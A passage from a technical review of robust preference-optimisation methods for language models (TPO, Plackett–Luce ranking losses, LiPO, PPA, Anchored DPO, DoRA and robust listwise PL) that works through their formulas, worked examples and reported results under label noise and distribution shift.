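The tests follow TPO's own categories, one for each component. None of them changes how the responses were produced, which TPO also leaves fixed. They measure whether the model ranks given pairs correctly, not the quality of the text it writes.

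Some of the shifts also lie outside the set that TPO guards against. The total-variation distance between equal group shares and the training shares is 0.317, but the largest group radius in the search was 0.1. When the new reward reverses a pair's order, the label probability changes by 1, but the largest label radius was 0.2. The worst-case guarantee therefore does not apply to these tests, and any gain must come from the components' other effects on training.

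The group test is also rather easy. It changes how often each kind of text occurs, but one reward function labels every group, so the groups don't disagree. The preference shift is fairly mild too. DPO's accuracy fell by only 3.9 points on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.8 on LLaMA-3.2-1B, so the two versions of the reward must agree on most test pairs.

### What each component adds

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged over three training runs. The first five columns are average accuracies, and the last is the accuracy on the worst of the six groups under the combined shift.

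| Method | No shift | Groups | Prompts | Preferences | Combined | Combined, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 86.87 | 81.80 | 83.17 | 82.93 | 82.60 | 76.40 |
| Dr. DPO | 84.81 | 81.65 | 82.75 | 82.24 | 81.27 | 75.22 |
| WDPO | 84.87 | 82.72 | 85.08 | 84.01 | 84.21 | 78.76 |
| TPO, groups only | 84.90 | 82.96 | 83.46 | 82.31 | 82.06 | 76.11 |
| TPO, prompts only | 85.93 | 82.84 | 84.69 | 85.02 | 84.37 | 79.65 |
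| TPO, labels only | 85.64 | 82.77 | 84.30 | 83.28 | 83.24 | 76.11 |
| TPO, all three | 86.95 | 84.61 | 85.47 | 85.44 | 85.25 | 79.94 |

Full TPO has the highest average in every column. Under the combined shift, it beats DPO by 2.65 points. The prompt component alone beats DPO by 1.77 points and the label component alone by 0.64, while the group component alone does slightly worse than DPO.

Adding the label and group components to the prompt component raises the average by 0.88 points. This may be noise, because the standard deviations over the three runs are 0.78 for full TPO and 0.39 for the prompt component alone. The worst-group score rises by 0.29 points. All the worst-group scores in the last column are multiples of 1/339, which suggests three runs on a group of 113 test pairs. If so, full TPO got one more answer right over the three runs than the prompt component did, 271 instead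 of 270. Jian and Yang conclude that the three components complement each other, but the worst-group result barely supports this. They also didn't test the components two at a time, which would have shown whether the label or the group component raised the average.

The component named after a type of shift was not always the one that helped most against it. When only the group shares changed, the group component raised worst-group accuracy from 76.15% to 76.76%, while the prompt component raised it to 80.43%. A group radius of at most 0.1 may be too small to help much.

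On LLaMA-3.2-1B, by contrast, no component stands out. Under the combined shift, DPO averages 87.44%, each component alone scores between 87.5% and 87.9%, and full TPO reaches 88.31%. On the worst group, full TPO scores 83.19% and DPO scores 82.61%. By the same arithmetic, this difference is probably two answers out of 345. The prompt component alone does no better than DPO on that group.

WDPO, the closest relative of the prompt component, changes in a similar way between the two models. It beats DPO under all four shifts on Qwen but has a lower average than DPO in every test on LLaMA. Dr. DPO has a lower average than DPO in every test on both models. This is understandable because a fixed reward function labelled the pairs, so, unlike in HH, there are no annotation errors for Dr. DPO to discount.

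### Gains with and without a shift

Jian and Yang also compared full TPO with DPO on two models with 3 billion parameters. The shifted columns average the four shift tests:

| Model | DPO, no shift | TPO, no shift | Gain | DPO, shifted | TPO, shifted | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 86.87 | 86.95 | 0.08 | 82.63 | 85.19 | 2.57 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.60 | 79.69 | 1.09 | 76.08 | 80.03 | 3.95 |
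| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 88.75 | 90.57 | 1.82 | 87.60 | 88.70 | 1.11 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 85.24 | 90.55 | 5.31 | 83.98 | 89.22 | 5.24 |

On the Qwen models, TPO's gain is larger under a shift, as expected from a robust method. On the LLaMA models, the gain is at least as large without a shift, so TPO seems to improve training in general for those models. Jian and Yang point out that, within each family, TPO helps more where DPO's accuracy is lower. Oddly, DPO does worse on the larger model in both families, which may mean the 3B baselines needed more training or different settings.

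Combining the three shifts also doesn't always make the test harder. Under the combined shift, DPO scores higher with Qwen2.5-0.5B than it does under the group shift alone, and higher with LLaMA-3.2-1B than it does under the preference shift alone.

### Flipped training labels

In a separate experiment on LLaMA-3.2-1B, Jian and Yang flipped between 10% and 40% of the training labels and kept the test labels clean. They flipped labels either at random or on the pairs with the largest reward differences. They switched off TPO's group and prompt components, so the experiment tested only the worst-case label loss. They present the results as curves.

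When labels were flipped at random, rDPO did best, as expected from its noise model. TPO generally beat DPO and was close to Dr. DPO. When the flips targeted pairs with large reward differences, Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates, but TPO did best at high rates. Jian and Yang suggest that TPO's penalty on large margins helps by reducing overconfidence.

This explanation is plausible. At 0.2, the largest radius Jian and Yang tried, the penalty removes any benefit from raising a pair's margin above 1.39, which limits how much the model can learn from any label, right or wrong. Dr. DPO uses the model's own ranking to identify bad labels, and that ranking becomes unreliable when a large share of the clearest pairs are mislabelled. rDPO's correction assumes random flips, and the largest flip rate in its search was 0.2, half the highest rate in the experiment. They did not compare TPO with cDPO,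 which would have been the most informative comparison because its loss is the same as TPO's label loss for positive margins.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

For a test of general ability, Jian and Yang trained three LLaMA models for one epoch on prompts from UltraFeedback. The models' own responses formed the pairs, the ArmoRM reward model labelled them, and the dataset's categories served as groups. The table uses the label radius with the highest mean for each model:

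| Model and label radius | Mean of six benchmarks, DPO | TPO | IFEval, DPO | TPO | Mean of the other five, DPO | TPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B, ρ^S = 0.01 | 28.3 | 28.8 | 51.3 | 53.0 | 23.7 | 23.9 |
| 3B, ρ^S = 0.05 | 37.5 | 38.2 | 61.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| 8B, ρ^S = 0.005 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 75.4 | 79.6 | 35.1 | 35.7 |

Most of the gain comes from IFEval, the instruction-following test, as it did for KLDPO at 1B. The best radius varies by a factor of ten between models, with no clear trend. The results have no error bars. Of the four methods tested on the 1B model, Dr. DPO has the highest mean, at 28.95, followed by TPO at 28.77, DPO at 28.30 and WDPO at 28.00. In the emotion tests, by contrast, Dr. DPO had the worst average rank.

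The DPO baseline is much stronger here than in the leaderboard experiment by Xu and colleagues, scoring 19.5% on hard mathematics where their 8B DPO model scored 3%. TPO's lead over DPO is also smaller, at about 1 point compared with about 5 for KLDPO. The training data differ, but the contrast supports the suspicion that KLDPO's large lead came partly from a damaged baseline.

### Choosing the radii

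TPO needs a radius for each of its three levels. In principle, each group can have its own prompt and label radii, which would make 13 radii for six groups. Even when the groups share radii, the search ranges allow 480 combinations of settings, whereas Dr. DPO has only one main parameter to tune. The larger search gives TPO more chances to find a setting that does well by luck, although Jian and Yang say they tuned the baselines over comparable ranges where possible.

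The TPO paper reports that the group radius has little effect on LLaMA-3.2-1B. Accuracy rises with the prompt radius at first and then levels off, which is consistent with the cap on the shift no longer applying. The label radius matters most, and setting it too large lowers accuracy.

Together, the three components added about 15 minutes to the training of the 1B model on two H100 GPUs. The prompt component added about 10 minutes because it needs an extra gradient for every pair, and the label component added one minute.

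The choice of validation data is a bigger problem than the computing time. Jian and Yang selected the settings by average accuracy on validation pairs with the same groups, prompts and reward as the training data. Such pairs can show that a radius is harmful under the original conditions, but not whether it is large enough to protect against a shift in those conditions.

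## What changes when the label is a ranking

The label on a preference pair can be wrong in only one way, and all the label corrections so far rely on this. But many datasets hold more than two responses per prompt. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) points out that ranking several responses at once spreads the time spent reading the prompt over more judgements. For example, a ranking of four responses gives the order of six pairs.

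### The Plackett–Luce loss

A ranking label is the observed order, best to worst, of a fixed list of K responses to one prompt. The Plackett–Luce (PL) model treats it as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of the K responses, then the best of those that remain, until one is left. At each stage, the chance of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. If $r_k$ is the reward of the response in place k, the probability of the observed ranking is

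$$P(\text{ranking}\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r_j}}$$

Rafailov and colleagues turned this into a training loss in an appendix, without testing it. As with pairs, each reward is the response's implicit score $g_k$ plus β log Z(x). At each stage, the second term multiplies the numerator and the whole denominator by the same factor, so it cancels:

$$\frac{e^{g_k+\beta\log Z(x)}}{\sum_{j\ge k}e^{g_j+\beta\log Z(x)}}=\frac{e^{g_k}}{\sum_{j\ge k}e^{g_j}}$$

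The negative log-probability of the ranking is then

$$\ell_{\text{PL}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big[\log\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{g_j}-g_k\Big]$$

The sum stops at K − 1 because only one response is left at the last stage. With K = 2, the sum has a single term, log(e^{g₁} + e^{g₂}) − g₁, which equals log(1 + e^{−(g₁−g₂)}), the DPO loss. When training starts, all scores are zero, so every ranking has a loss of log K!, or 1.79 for three responses and 3.18 for four.

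Suppose responses A, B and C have implicit scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the label ranks them in that order. The first choice contributes log(e² + e + 1) − 2 = 0.408 to the loss and the second contributes log(e + 1) − 1 = 0.313, for a total of 0.721. Splitting the ranking into three pairs and adding their DPO losses instead gives 0.313 + 0.313 + 0.127 = 0.753. The two losses are close here, but they differ more when the label contradicts the scores. The table covers all six possible labels. Kendall's tau here is the share of pairs that a label puts in the same order as A, B, C minus the share it puts in the opposite order.

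| Observed ranking | Reversed pairs | Kendall's tau | PL loss | Sum of pairwise losses | Probability under PL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | none | 1 | 0.721 | 0.753 | 48.6% |
| B, A, C | A–B | 0.33 | 1.535 | 1.753 | 21.6% |
| A, C, B | B–C | 0.33 | 1.721 | 1.753 | 17.9% |
| C, A, B | A–C, B–C | −0.33 | 2.721 | 3.753 | 6.6% |
| B, C, A | A–B, A–C | −0.33 | 3.535 | 3.753 | 2.9% |
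| C, B, A | all three | −1 | 3.721 | 4.753 | 2.4% |

### Why pairwise noise models do not carry over

For a pair, the flip rate fully describes the label noise. A list of four responses has 23 possible wrong rankings and a list of eight has 40,319, and a noise model has to specify how often each one occurs.

These errors also differ in severity. In the example, swapping the last two responses raises the loss from 0.721 to 1.721, and promoting the last response to first place raises it to 2.721. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, the expected loss is 0.821 when all the errors are swaps of the last two and 0.921 when all are promotions. The number of reversed pairs doesn't fully determine severity. Promoting C to the top and demoting A to the bottom each reverse two pairs, but the PL loss is 0.814 higher for the demotion.

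Errors within a ranking are also correlated, because moving C from last to first reverses both A–C and B–C. Even the ordinary noise in the PL model is correlated in this way. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the model reverses A–C 11.9% of the time and B–C 26.9% of the time. If these reversals were independent, both would occur in 3.2% of rankings. Under the PL model, both occur in 9.0% of rankings, which is the probability that C comes first.

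Independent flips can also produce combinations of pair labels that no ranking could produce. Three pairs have eight possible labellings, but three responses have only six rankings. The other two labellings are cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If the correct ranking is A, B, C, flipping only A–C creates this cycle, so A–C can never be the only wrong pair in a ranking. If each pair flips independently 10% of the time, 9% of lists of three and 25% of lists of four contain a cycle.

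A developer could split each ranking into pairs and apply rDPO to them, but rDPO assumes the same flip rate for every pair. Suppose the correct ranking of three responses is A, B, C, and a tenth of the labelled rankings contain one swap of neighbouring responses. Half of these swap A and B, and half swap B and C. The pairs A–B and B–C are then each wrong 5% of the time, but A–C is never wrong. A flip rate of 5% is correct for A–B and B–C, but it makes rDPO correct A–C for errors that never occur.

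### PRO and LiPO

*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023) introduced PRO, an early method for training language models on rankings. PRO extends the Bradley–Terry comparison by contrasting the best response with all the others, then the second best with those below it, and so on. These comparisons are the stages of the PL model. The paper distinguishes PRO from PL models by purpose, since PL models traditionally combine many rankings of the same candidates, with one parameter per candidate, while PRO learns a general preference from rankings of different responses. The formula is the same, though, and Liu, Qin and colleagues treat PRO and the PL version of DPO as one loss.

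Their own framework, LiPO, borrows from learning to rank, the field that develops ranking methods for search engines. The prompt corresponds to the query, and the responses correspond to the documents. Each response has a quality label ψ between 0 and 1, usually from a reward model. The PL loss uses only the order of these labels, so it treats a list with labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as one with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. It also forces an order on tied responses.

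LiPO-λ, the variant that Liu, Qin and colleagues recommend, instead adds up the DPO losses of all pairs and gives each pair a weight:

$$\Delta_{ij}=\big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the rank of response i under the model's current scores. The first factor is large when the two labels differ a lot, and the second is large when one response is near the top and the other is well below it. If the model ranks both example lists correctly, the weights in the second list are 42 to 58 times smaller than in the first.

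Giving near-ties less weight may protect somewhat against noise, because annotators probably make most of their mistakes on them. But this requires labels that show how much better one response is than another. When people only rank three responses, LiPO gives every list the labels 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, so near-ties get the same weights as clear differences.

For the main experiments, Liu, Qin and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt from T5-large (770 million parameters) and labelled them with an 11-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives win rates against the dataset's target responses, according to the same reward model and to PaLM 2, a separate language model.

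| Loss | Reddit summaries, reward model | Reddit summaries, PaLM 2 | HH dialogues, reward model | HH dialogues, PaLM 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO on all pairs | 88.52 | 67.09 | 91.11 | 44.80 |
| PL | 88.27 | 67.13 | 90.61 | 43.25 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.60 | 68.26 | 92.60 | 47.90 |

The PL loss does no better than DPO trained on all the pairs from the same lists. LiPO-λ does better than both, although on the summaries the 95% confidence intervals (about ±1 point for PaLM 2) overlap. Human raters preferred LiPO-λ more clearly, choosing its summary as the best of three 40% of the time, compared with 19% for DPO and 16% for PL. For dialogues, the shares were 27%, 20% and 20%.

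A smaller test used OpenAssistant, a public dataset of conversations in which people ranked the responses. Models trained on about 2,600 prompts with three responses each had win rates of 27.10% with LiPO-λ, 25.48% with DPO and 23.54% with PL. The test set had only 155 prompts, so LiPO-λ led DPO by about 2.5 prompts and PL by about 5.5.

### More responses or a better loss

Most of the losses in the LiPO experiments performed better with longer lists, including DPO, which improved when it used all the pairs in a list instead of one sampled pair. LiPO-λ was the only loss that kept improving reliably as the lists grew. A comparison between lists and pairs can therefore mix the effect of the extra responses with the effect of the loss.

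Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, train on a measure from search evaluation, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG):

$$\text{NDCG}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{2^{\psi_j}-1}{\log_2(1+\tau_j)}$$

N is the largest value the sum can take, so a perfect order scores 1. With labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, a model that swaps the last two responses scores 0.957, and one that puts the worst response first scores 0.668. The places $\tau_j$ change in jumps, so NDCG has no useful gradient. Permutative Preference Alignment (PPA) therefore replaces sorting with a matrix that softly assigns responses to places. It rescales the matrix until every row and column sums to one.

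The first version of the paper, *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (2024), separates the two effects fairly well. The researchers built lists of eight responses from UltraFeedback answers and new samples from a Llama 3 model, and labelled them with the ArmoRM reward model. They trained two models with different losses and measured win rates against each model's fine-tuned starting point. The table averages four win rates, two from reward models and two from GPT-4 Turbo.

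| Training loss | Qwen2-0.5B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, best response against worst | 57.1 | 67.4 |
| DPO, best response against each other response | 58.1 | 79.2 |
| DPO, all pairs | 58.7 | 78.3 |
| LambdaRank, the weighting behind LiPO-λ | 58.8 | 80.7 |
| PL | 58.2 | 79.4 |
| PPA | 60.2 | 80.9 |

On Mistral, using all the pairs instead of one raises the average by 10.9 points, while replacing the all-pairs loss with PL adds another 1.1. Most of the advantage of lists on Mistral therefore comes from the additional responses. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a wider range of rejected responses helps because the worst response alone is often too easy to reject. On Qwen, PL is slightly worse than all pairs. PPA has the highest average on both models, but its lead over LambdaRank on Mistral is 0.1 points, and the results have no error bars.

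Performance tended to fall as the soft sorting came closer to the true ranking measure, NDCG. Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to flat regions without a gradient, and partly to lists with several good responses of similar quality, where enforcing an exact order can make good responses less likely. Near-equal responses also matter for noise, because their order is the least reliable part of a ranking. The rankings in these experiments came from a reward model, although the paper's later title refers to human judgements.

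*Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models* reports that a PL version of DPO consistently beat pairwise baselines in image generation. This result is more favourable to PL than either language-model comparison, but it comes from different kinds of models and feedback.

### Soft labels in Anchored DPO

Anchored DPO, which Wang (2025), in *ADPO*, proposes, replaces the hard order with probabilities. A list with estimated rewards $R_i$ gets a target distribution, and training matches the softmax of the implicit scores to it:

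$$q_i=\frac{e^{R_i/\beta_r}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\beta_r}},\qquad \ell=-\sum_i q_i\log\frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}}$$

The temperature $\beta_r$ controls how sharply the target favours the best response. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the target probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Responses with nearly equal rewards get nearly equal probabilities, so the model doesn't have to score them far apart. Wang presents this as an extension of the PL model, but the loss covers only that model's first stage, the choice of the best response. If the rewards are accurate, the first stage is enough, because its probabilities determine all the differences between scores. If the rewards are wrong, the method softens the target without correcting the error.

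The experiments used synthetic choices among four items and networks of at most 260,000 parameters, not language models. Wang tested four types of corruption at three severity levels and measured the probability the trained network gave the truly best item. Wang credits list training with the best result in 9 of the 12 settings, but the paper's results table shows lists best in 7 and pairs in 5. The list column also shows the best of three variants in each setting, which gives lists an advantage.

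Lists did not have a clear advantage under severe noise. With heavy Gaussian noise and outliers, the best list method scored 0.765 and anchored pairs with hard labels scored 0.770. When an adversary flipped 20% of the pairwise winners, the scores were 0.751 and 0.756. Wang does not explain how flipping pairwise winners changes a list's target, so it is unclear whether lists and pairs faced the same corruption.

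The paper's headline gains of 12% to 79% over "standard DPO" are not evidence that lists work better than pairs, because that baseline omits the reference model. For pairs, subtracting the reference model's score from each response's score gives the same result as subtracting the reference's score difference from the policy's, so Anchored DPO with hard pairwise labels is ordinary DPO. Wang also pre-trained the reference network on clean data, which the baseline never saw. With a randomly initialised reference, the gain under heavy noise was 8% to 15%.

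### DoRA and responses from several sources

DoRA (distribution-aware optimisation for robust alignment) applies distributionally robust optimisation to lists. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, designed it for datasets that mix human-preferred responses with synthetic ones. In terms of the three factors of an example's probability, they are concerned with the responses given the prompt, which TPO and DPO-PRO leave fixed. They assume that the training responses come from a mixture:

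$$P(y\mid x)=\alpha\,Q_0(y\mid x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\beta_i\,Q_i(y\mid x)$$

Q₀ is the target distribution, the other Q's are sources such as particular language models, and n is the number of responses in a list. A KL adversary reweights lists using only their loss, so DoRA first estimates how closely each list's responses resemble the target.

For each source, a small classifier based on BERT is trained to distinguish target responses from the rest. If the two classes are equally common and an ideal classifier gives a response probability c of coming from the target, the response is c/(1 − c) times as likely under the target as under its source. This ratio is 1 at c = 0.5 and 99 at c = 0.99. DoRA divides each ratio by its source's share of the mixture and averages the results over the list to get a calibration weight w. A constant of 1/n in each denominator prevents extreme values. With four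 equally common sources, probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 give a weight of about 1.54.

This average is a heuristic. The true likelihood ratio for a list of independent responses would be a product, which would give more weight to lists in which every response looked like the target. A model would learn little from such lists about what to avoid.

DoRA then puts the calibration weight inside the KL-robust loss:

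$$\mathcal L_{\text{DoRA}}=\lambda\log\mathbb E_{\hat P}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{w\,\ell}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]$$

The loss ℓ can be DPO for a pair, PL for a ranking, or almost any other preference loss. If every w is 1, this is KLDPO's penalised loss with λ as the temperature. In the earlier dataset of three pairs with margins of 2, 0.5 and −1.5, KLDPO puts 86% of the gradient weight on pair 3 at λ = 1. If the classifiers give pair 3 a calibration weight w of 0.2 and the others 1, its share under DoRA falls to 24%. If they give it a weight of 2, its share rises to over 98%. DoRA can thus raise or lower the influence of a high-loss example based on evidence from outside the loss.

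The formula differs slightly from the worst case around the target distribution. If w were an exact likelihood ratio, an adversary with a KL budget around Q₀ would lead to λ log E[w·exp(ℓ/λ)], with w outside the exponential. Zhu, Liu and colleagues instead multiply the loss by w before the adversary acts, so the combined weights need not sum to one. The paper also places w inconsistently, inside the exponential in the algorithm but outside the logarithm in the ablation table, where it would only rescale the loss of a whole batch.

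### Results on pairs and lists of four

Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and used GPT-4o to compare the models' responses with the preferred ones in the datasets. On ordinary HH pairs, DoRA raised DPO's win rate from 74.8% to 75.4% on Mistral and from 72.9% to 75.4% on Llama. rDPO reached 77.8% on Mistral and 74.2% on Llama, while Dr. DPO reached 75.2% and 73.0%. The researchers claim that DoRA had the lowest loss rate among these methods. This is true on Llama, but on Mistral DoRA lost 21.4% of comparisons and rDPO lost 20.0%.

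To build lists, they added two responses from Mistral-7B-Instruct to each original pair and used a reward model to score all four. Besides the PL loss, the experiments cover RRHF, which compares all pairs in the list, and LIRE, which weights the probability of each response by its reward. The table gives win rates for Mistral, including versions with only the KL adversary or only the calibration weights.

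| Data and loss | Ordinary training | Adversary only | Weights only | DoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH, PL | 75.0 | 76.0 | 74.5 | 78.0 |
| HH, RRHF | 76.5 | 77.0 | 80.5 | 79.8 |
| HH, LIRE | 72.8 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 84.0 |
| Summaries, PL | 53.3 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 55.3 |
| Summaries, RRHF | 70.0 | 52.8 | 48.3 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, LIRE | 82.5 | 70.0 | 78.3 | 81.0 |

On Llama, DoRA raised the PL win rate from 81.0% to 82.5% on HH and from 54.5% to 59.0% on summaries. Each win rate comes from 400 test prompts and has a standard error of about 2 points, so many of the individual gains could be noise. Noise is less likely to explain why DoRA beat ordinary training in 11 of the 12 comparisons across both models.

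The adversary alone lowered LIRE's win rate on both datasets, which suggests that the calibration weights helped. The RRHF results on summaries are harder to believe, because each component alone lowered the win rate by at least 17 points, yet the two together raised it by 2.

DoRA did not help PL on UltraFeedback. PL's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, fell from 18.80% to 18.27%, while LIRE's rose from 28.74% to 31.28%. Zhu, Liu and colleagues suggest that the classifiers worked less well because UltraFeedback's preferred responses come from several models rather than one. Using DoRA requires knowing which responses represent the target, and public datasets often lack this information.

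A response can also resemble the target without being good. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to make pizza dough, and the dataset's preferred answer lists flour, salt and water but no yeast. The model trained with ordinary LIRE included yeast. The DoRA version's recipe left it out but still included an instruction to let the dough rise.

DoRA shows that dataset-level robustness can extend to lists with little change, because the adversary needs only one loss per list. But the calibration weight depends on the responses, not their order, so it cannot show that a ranking is wrong. Suppose two lists each have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and a calibration weight of 1, but an error has moved the worst response to first place in one. At λ = 1, the adversary gives the wrongly ranked list e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of the other.

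Such errors are probably common in these experiments. The reward model that scored the HH lists agreed with the dataset's labels on only 74.6% of pairs. If those labels are right and the reward model is no more accurate on the other pairs, at least a quarter of its rankings contain an error.

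## Robust Plackett–Luce training

In the July 2026 paper *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, Wu and colleagues address errors in the rankings themselves, which can come from inconsistent annotators, near-ties, ratings too coarse to separate every response, and reward models. They keep the prompt and the K responses fixed and let an adversary change the ranking label. With K = 2, their loss is the worst-case label loss for pairs, so only the loss for longer lists is new.

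### The worst case over rankings

Ordinary Plackett–Luce (PL) training treats the observed ranking R* as certain. Robust PL lets the adversary choose any distribution P over the K! rankings whose total-variation distance from the distribution that gives R* probability 1 is at most ρ. This distance is 1 − P(R*), because it is half the sum of the absolute differences, and the observed ranking loses 1 − P(R*) of its probability while the other rankings gain the same amount in total. The adversary can therefore move up to ρ of the probability away from the observed ranking and distribute it among the others in any way.

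The expected loss is linear in the probabilities, so the adversary does best by moving the full share to the single ranking with the highest loss:

$$\ell_{\text{rob}}=(1-\rho)\,\ell_{\text{PL}}(R^*)+\rho\,\max_{R}\,\ell_{\text{PL}}(R)$$

In the earlier list, A, B and C have implicit scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the label ranks them in that order. The nominal loss is 0.721. The worst of the six rankings is C, B, A, with a loss of 3.721. At ρ = 0.1, the robust loss is 0.9 × 0.721 + 0.1 × 3.721 = 1.021.

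### Finding the worst ranking with a sort

The maximum runs over K! rankings, which is 24 for four responses and 3.6 million for ten. Wu and colleagues prove that no search is necessary, because the worst ranking always lists the responses in ascending order of score. The proof swaps neighbours. It starts by splitting the PL loss into two sums:

$$\ell_{\text{PL}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}g_k+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{g_j}$$

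The first sum is the same for every ranking. The second adds up, stage by stage, the logarithm of the total for the responses that are still available. Suppose that the responses in places t and t + 1 have scores a and b, with a > b, and let S be the sum of $e^{g_j}$ over all later places. Swapping the two leaves nearly every stage unchanged. Up to stage t, both are still available whatever their order, and from stage t + 2 on, neither is. Only stage t + 1 changes, because the response left over from the pair is now the one with the higher score. The swap therefore raises the loss by

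$$\log\frac{e^{a}+S}{e^{b}+S}>0$$

If a ranking is not in ascending order of score, it has at least one pair of neighbouring responses with the higher score first, and swapping them raises the loss. Repeating such swaps eventually puts the responses in ascending order, which therefore has the highest loss. Responses with equal scores can appear in either order.

In the example, the initial ranking A, B, C has a loss of 0.721. The swaps change it to A, C, B (loss 1.721), then to C, A, B (loss 2.721) and finally to C, B, A (loss 3.721).

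Robust PL therefore needs one sort and a second evaluation of the loss, using scores that training already computes. The experiments use lists of four, for which trying all 24 rankings would also have taken little compute, so the theorem matters more for long lists and for the convergence proofs.

The worst ranking is also very unlikely. Under total variation, every wrong ranking is equally far from the observed one, so swapping two near-ties uses as much of the radius as reversing the whole list. If the adversary could only swap one pair of neighbours, it could raise the loss in the example by at most 0.1 instead of 0.3. This smaller ambiguity set would be more realistic for near-ties, which are one of the paper's main motivations. Wu and colleagues mention richer ambiguity sets as future work.

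### What the correction does to a good and a bad label

The table compares the two losses at ρ = 0.1 for the correct label and for one that wrongly moves C to first place. The last three columns give the push on each score, which is the negative gradient. A positive number means training raises the score.

| Observed ranking and loss function | Loss | Push on A (score 2) | Push on B (score 1) | Push on C (score 0) |
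| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C with PL | 0.721 | 0.335 | 0.024 | −0.359 |
| A, B, C with robust PL | 1.021 | 0.162 | 0.070 | −0.232 |
| C, A, B with PL | 2.721 | −0.396 | −0.514 | 0.910 |
| C, A, B with robust PL | 2.821 | −0.496 | −0.414 | 0.910 |

When the label agrees with the scores, the correction weakens the gradient that spreads them further apart. Ordinary PL on a single label would widen the gaps without limit, whereas the robust PL loss at ρ = 0.1 reaches its minimum when A leads B by 1.59 and B leads C by 2.29.

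When the label is wrong, the correction does very little. It pushes C up exactly as strongly as ordinary PL does, because the worst ranking also puts C first, and it pushes A, the best response, down more strongly. Like the worst-case label loss for pairs, robust PL limits the model's confidence but does not give less weight to a ranking that contradicts the model.

### Whether pairs could do the same

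Wu and colleagues stress that for three or more responses their correction is intrinsically listwise and does not reduce to independent corrections for pairs. This is true of the formula, but less true of the protection it provides.

Suppose a developer splits each ranking into all its pairs and lets an adversary flip each pair's label with probability up to ρ. This pairwise adversary flips only the pairs on which the label and the scores agree. The adversary in robust PL replaces the observed ranking with the ascending order of the scores, also with probability ρ. This reverses those same pairs and keeps the rest. Ties aside, both adversaries therefore flip each pair with the same probability. In robust PL the flips all happen together, but this does not change the expected sum of pairwise losses.

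The two methods differ in their loss. The three pairs in the example have margins of 1, 1 and 2, so the pairwise correction adds 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and raises the total from 0.753 to 1.153, while robust PL adds 0.3. Both methods stop the scores from spreading at nearly the same point, with gaps of 1.63 between neighbours in the pairwise version. A developer who already trains on all pairs could get very similar protection by using the worst-case label loss, but the experiments do not include that comparison.

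### Offline and online guarantees

The theory assumes a log-linear model with a finite set of responses and bounded features and parameters. Every score is then linear in the parameters, apart from a term that cancels, so each stage of the PL loss is convex. The maximum over rankings is also convex, so every local minimum of the robust loss is a global minimum.

Wu and colleagues show that, for a fixed dataset, averaging the parameters over T steps of stochastic subgradient descent gives a robust loss within ε of the minimum after O(1/ε²) samples. If features have length at most 1 and parameters have length at most B, the bound on this gap is 4KB/√T, leaving out the paper's term for gradient noise. For K = 4 and B = 1, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 after 25,600 steps.

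The paper contrasts this rate with the Õ(1/ε⁴) that Wu and colleagues cite for TV-DR-DPO. The improvement comes mostly from the problem rather than the algorithm. The adversary in robust PL acts within each list, so a batch average doesn't have the bias that slows TV-DR-DPO, and the usual rate for convex losses applies. The worst-case label loss for pairs has the same advantage.

The online setting builds on SAIL. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, start from two nested problems: learning a reward from the current model's responses, and training the model on that reward. They use the DPO identity between rewards and models to merge the two into one. The gradient then has an extra part, because a change in the model also changes which responses it writes. Robust PL extends this to lists of K responses. If Y is the sampled list and R⁻ the ascending order, each sample contributes

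$$(1-\rho)\,\nabla\ell_{\text{PL}}(R^*)+\rho\,\nabla\ell_{\text{PL}}(R^{-})+\ell_{\text{rob}}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(Y\mid x)$$

The last term makes lists with a high robust loss less likely. The model can therefore lower the loss both by ranking responses better and by generating lists that are easier to rank.

The online objective is no longer convex. The guarantee has the same Moreau-envelope form and Õ(1/ε²) rate that Li and colleagues proved for pairs. The earlier proof assumes several constants that Wu and colleagues derive from the PL loss, but these constants grow quickly with list length. If the features and the distance from the reference parameters are at most 1, going from two responses to four multiplies the number of steps required for the guarantee by about 100.

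SAIL has a stronger convergence guarantee without an adversary. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that a version with a reverse KL penalty has global linear convergence under certain conditions. The result for robust SAIL does not include this penalty and does not rule out convergence to a poor stationary point.

### Two ways to corrupt a ranking

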